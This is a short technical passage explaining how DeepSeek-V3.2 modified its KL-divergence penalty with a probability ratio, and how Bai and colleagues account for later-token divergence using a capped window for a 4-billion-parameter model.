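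DeepSeek changed its penalty for this reason. The company found that tokens far less probable under the policy than under the reference produced huge, noisy updates that degraded the model's outputs. The version in *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability under the sampling policy. On a fresh batch this ratio equals 1, so the penalty keeps the same value, but its gradient changes because the ratio depends on the current policy. Differentiating the product cancels the exp(−ℓ) terms and leaves a strength of ℓ, as for K1 in the reward. The ratio also corrects for outdated samples, which many implementations of a penalty in the loss fail to do.

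The corrected penalty still treats each token separately. An early token influences which tokens follow, and so how much divergence builds up later, which means the full gradient for each token has to include that later divergence as well as the token's own. Bai and colleagues include it, but the full sum is noisy over a long output, so they cap each token's contribution and sometimes count only the next few tokens. For the 4-billion-parameter model, they suggest a window of 32 tokens.
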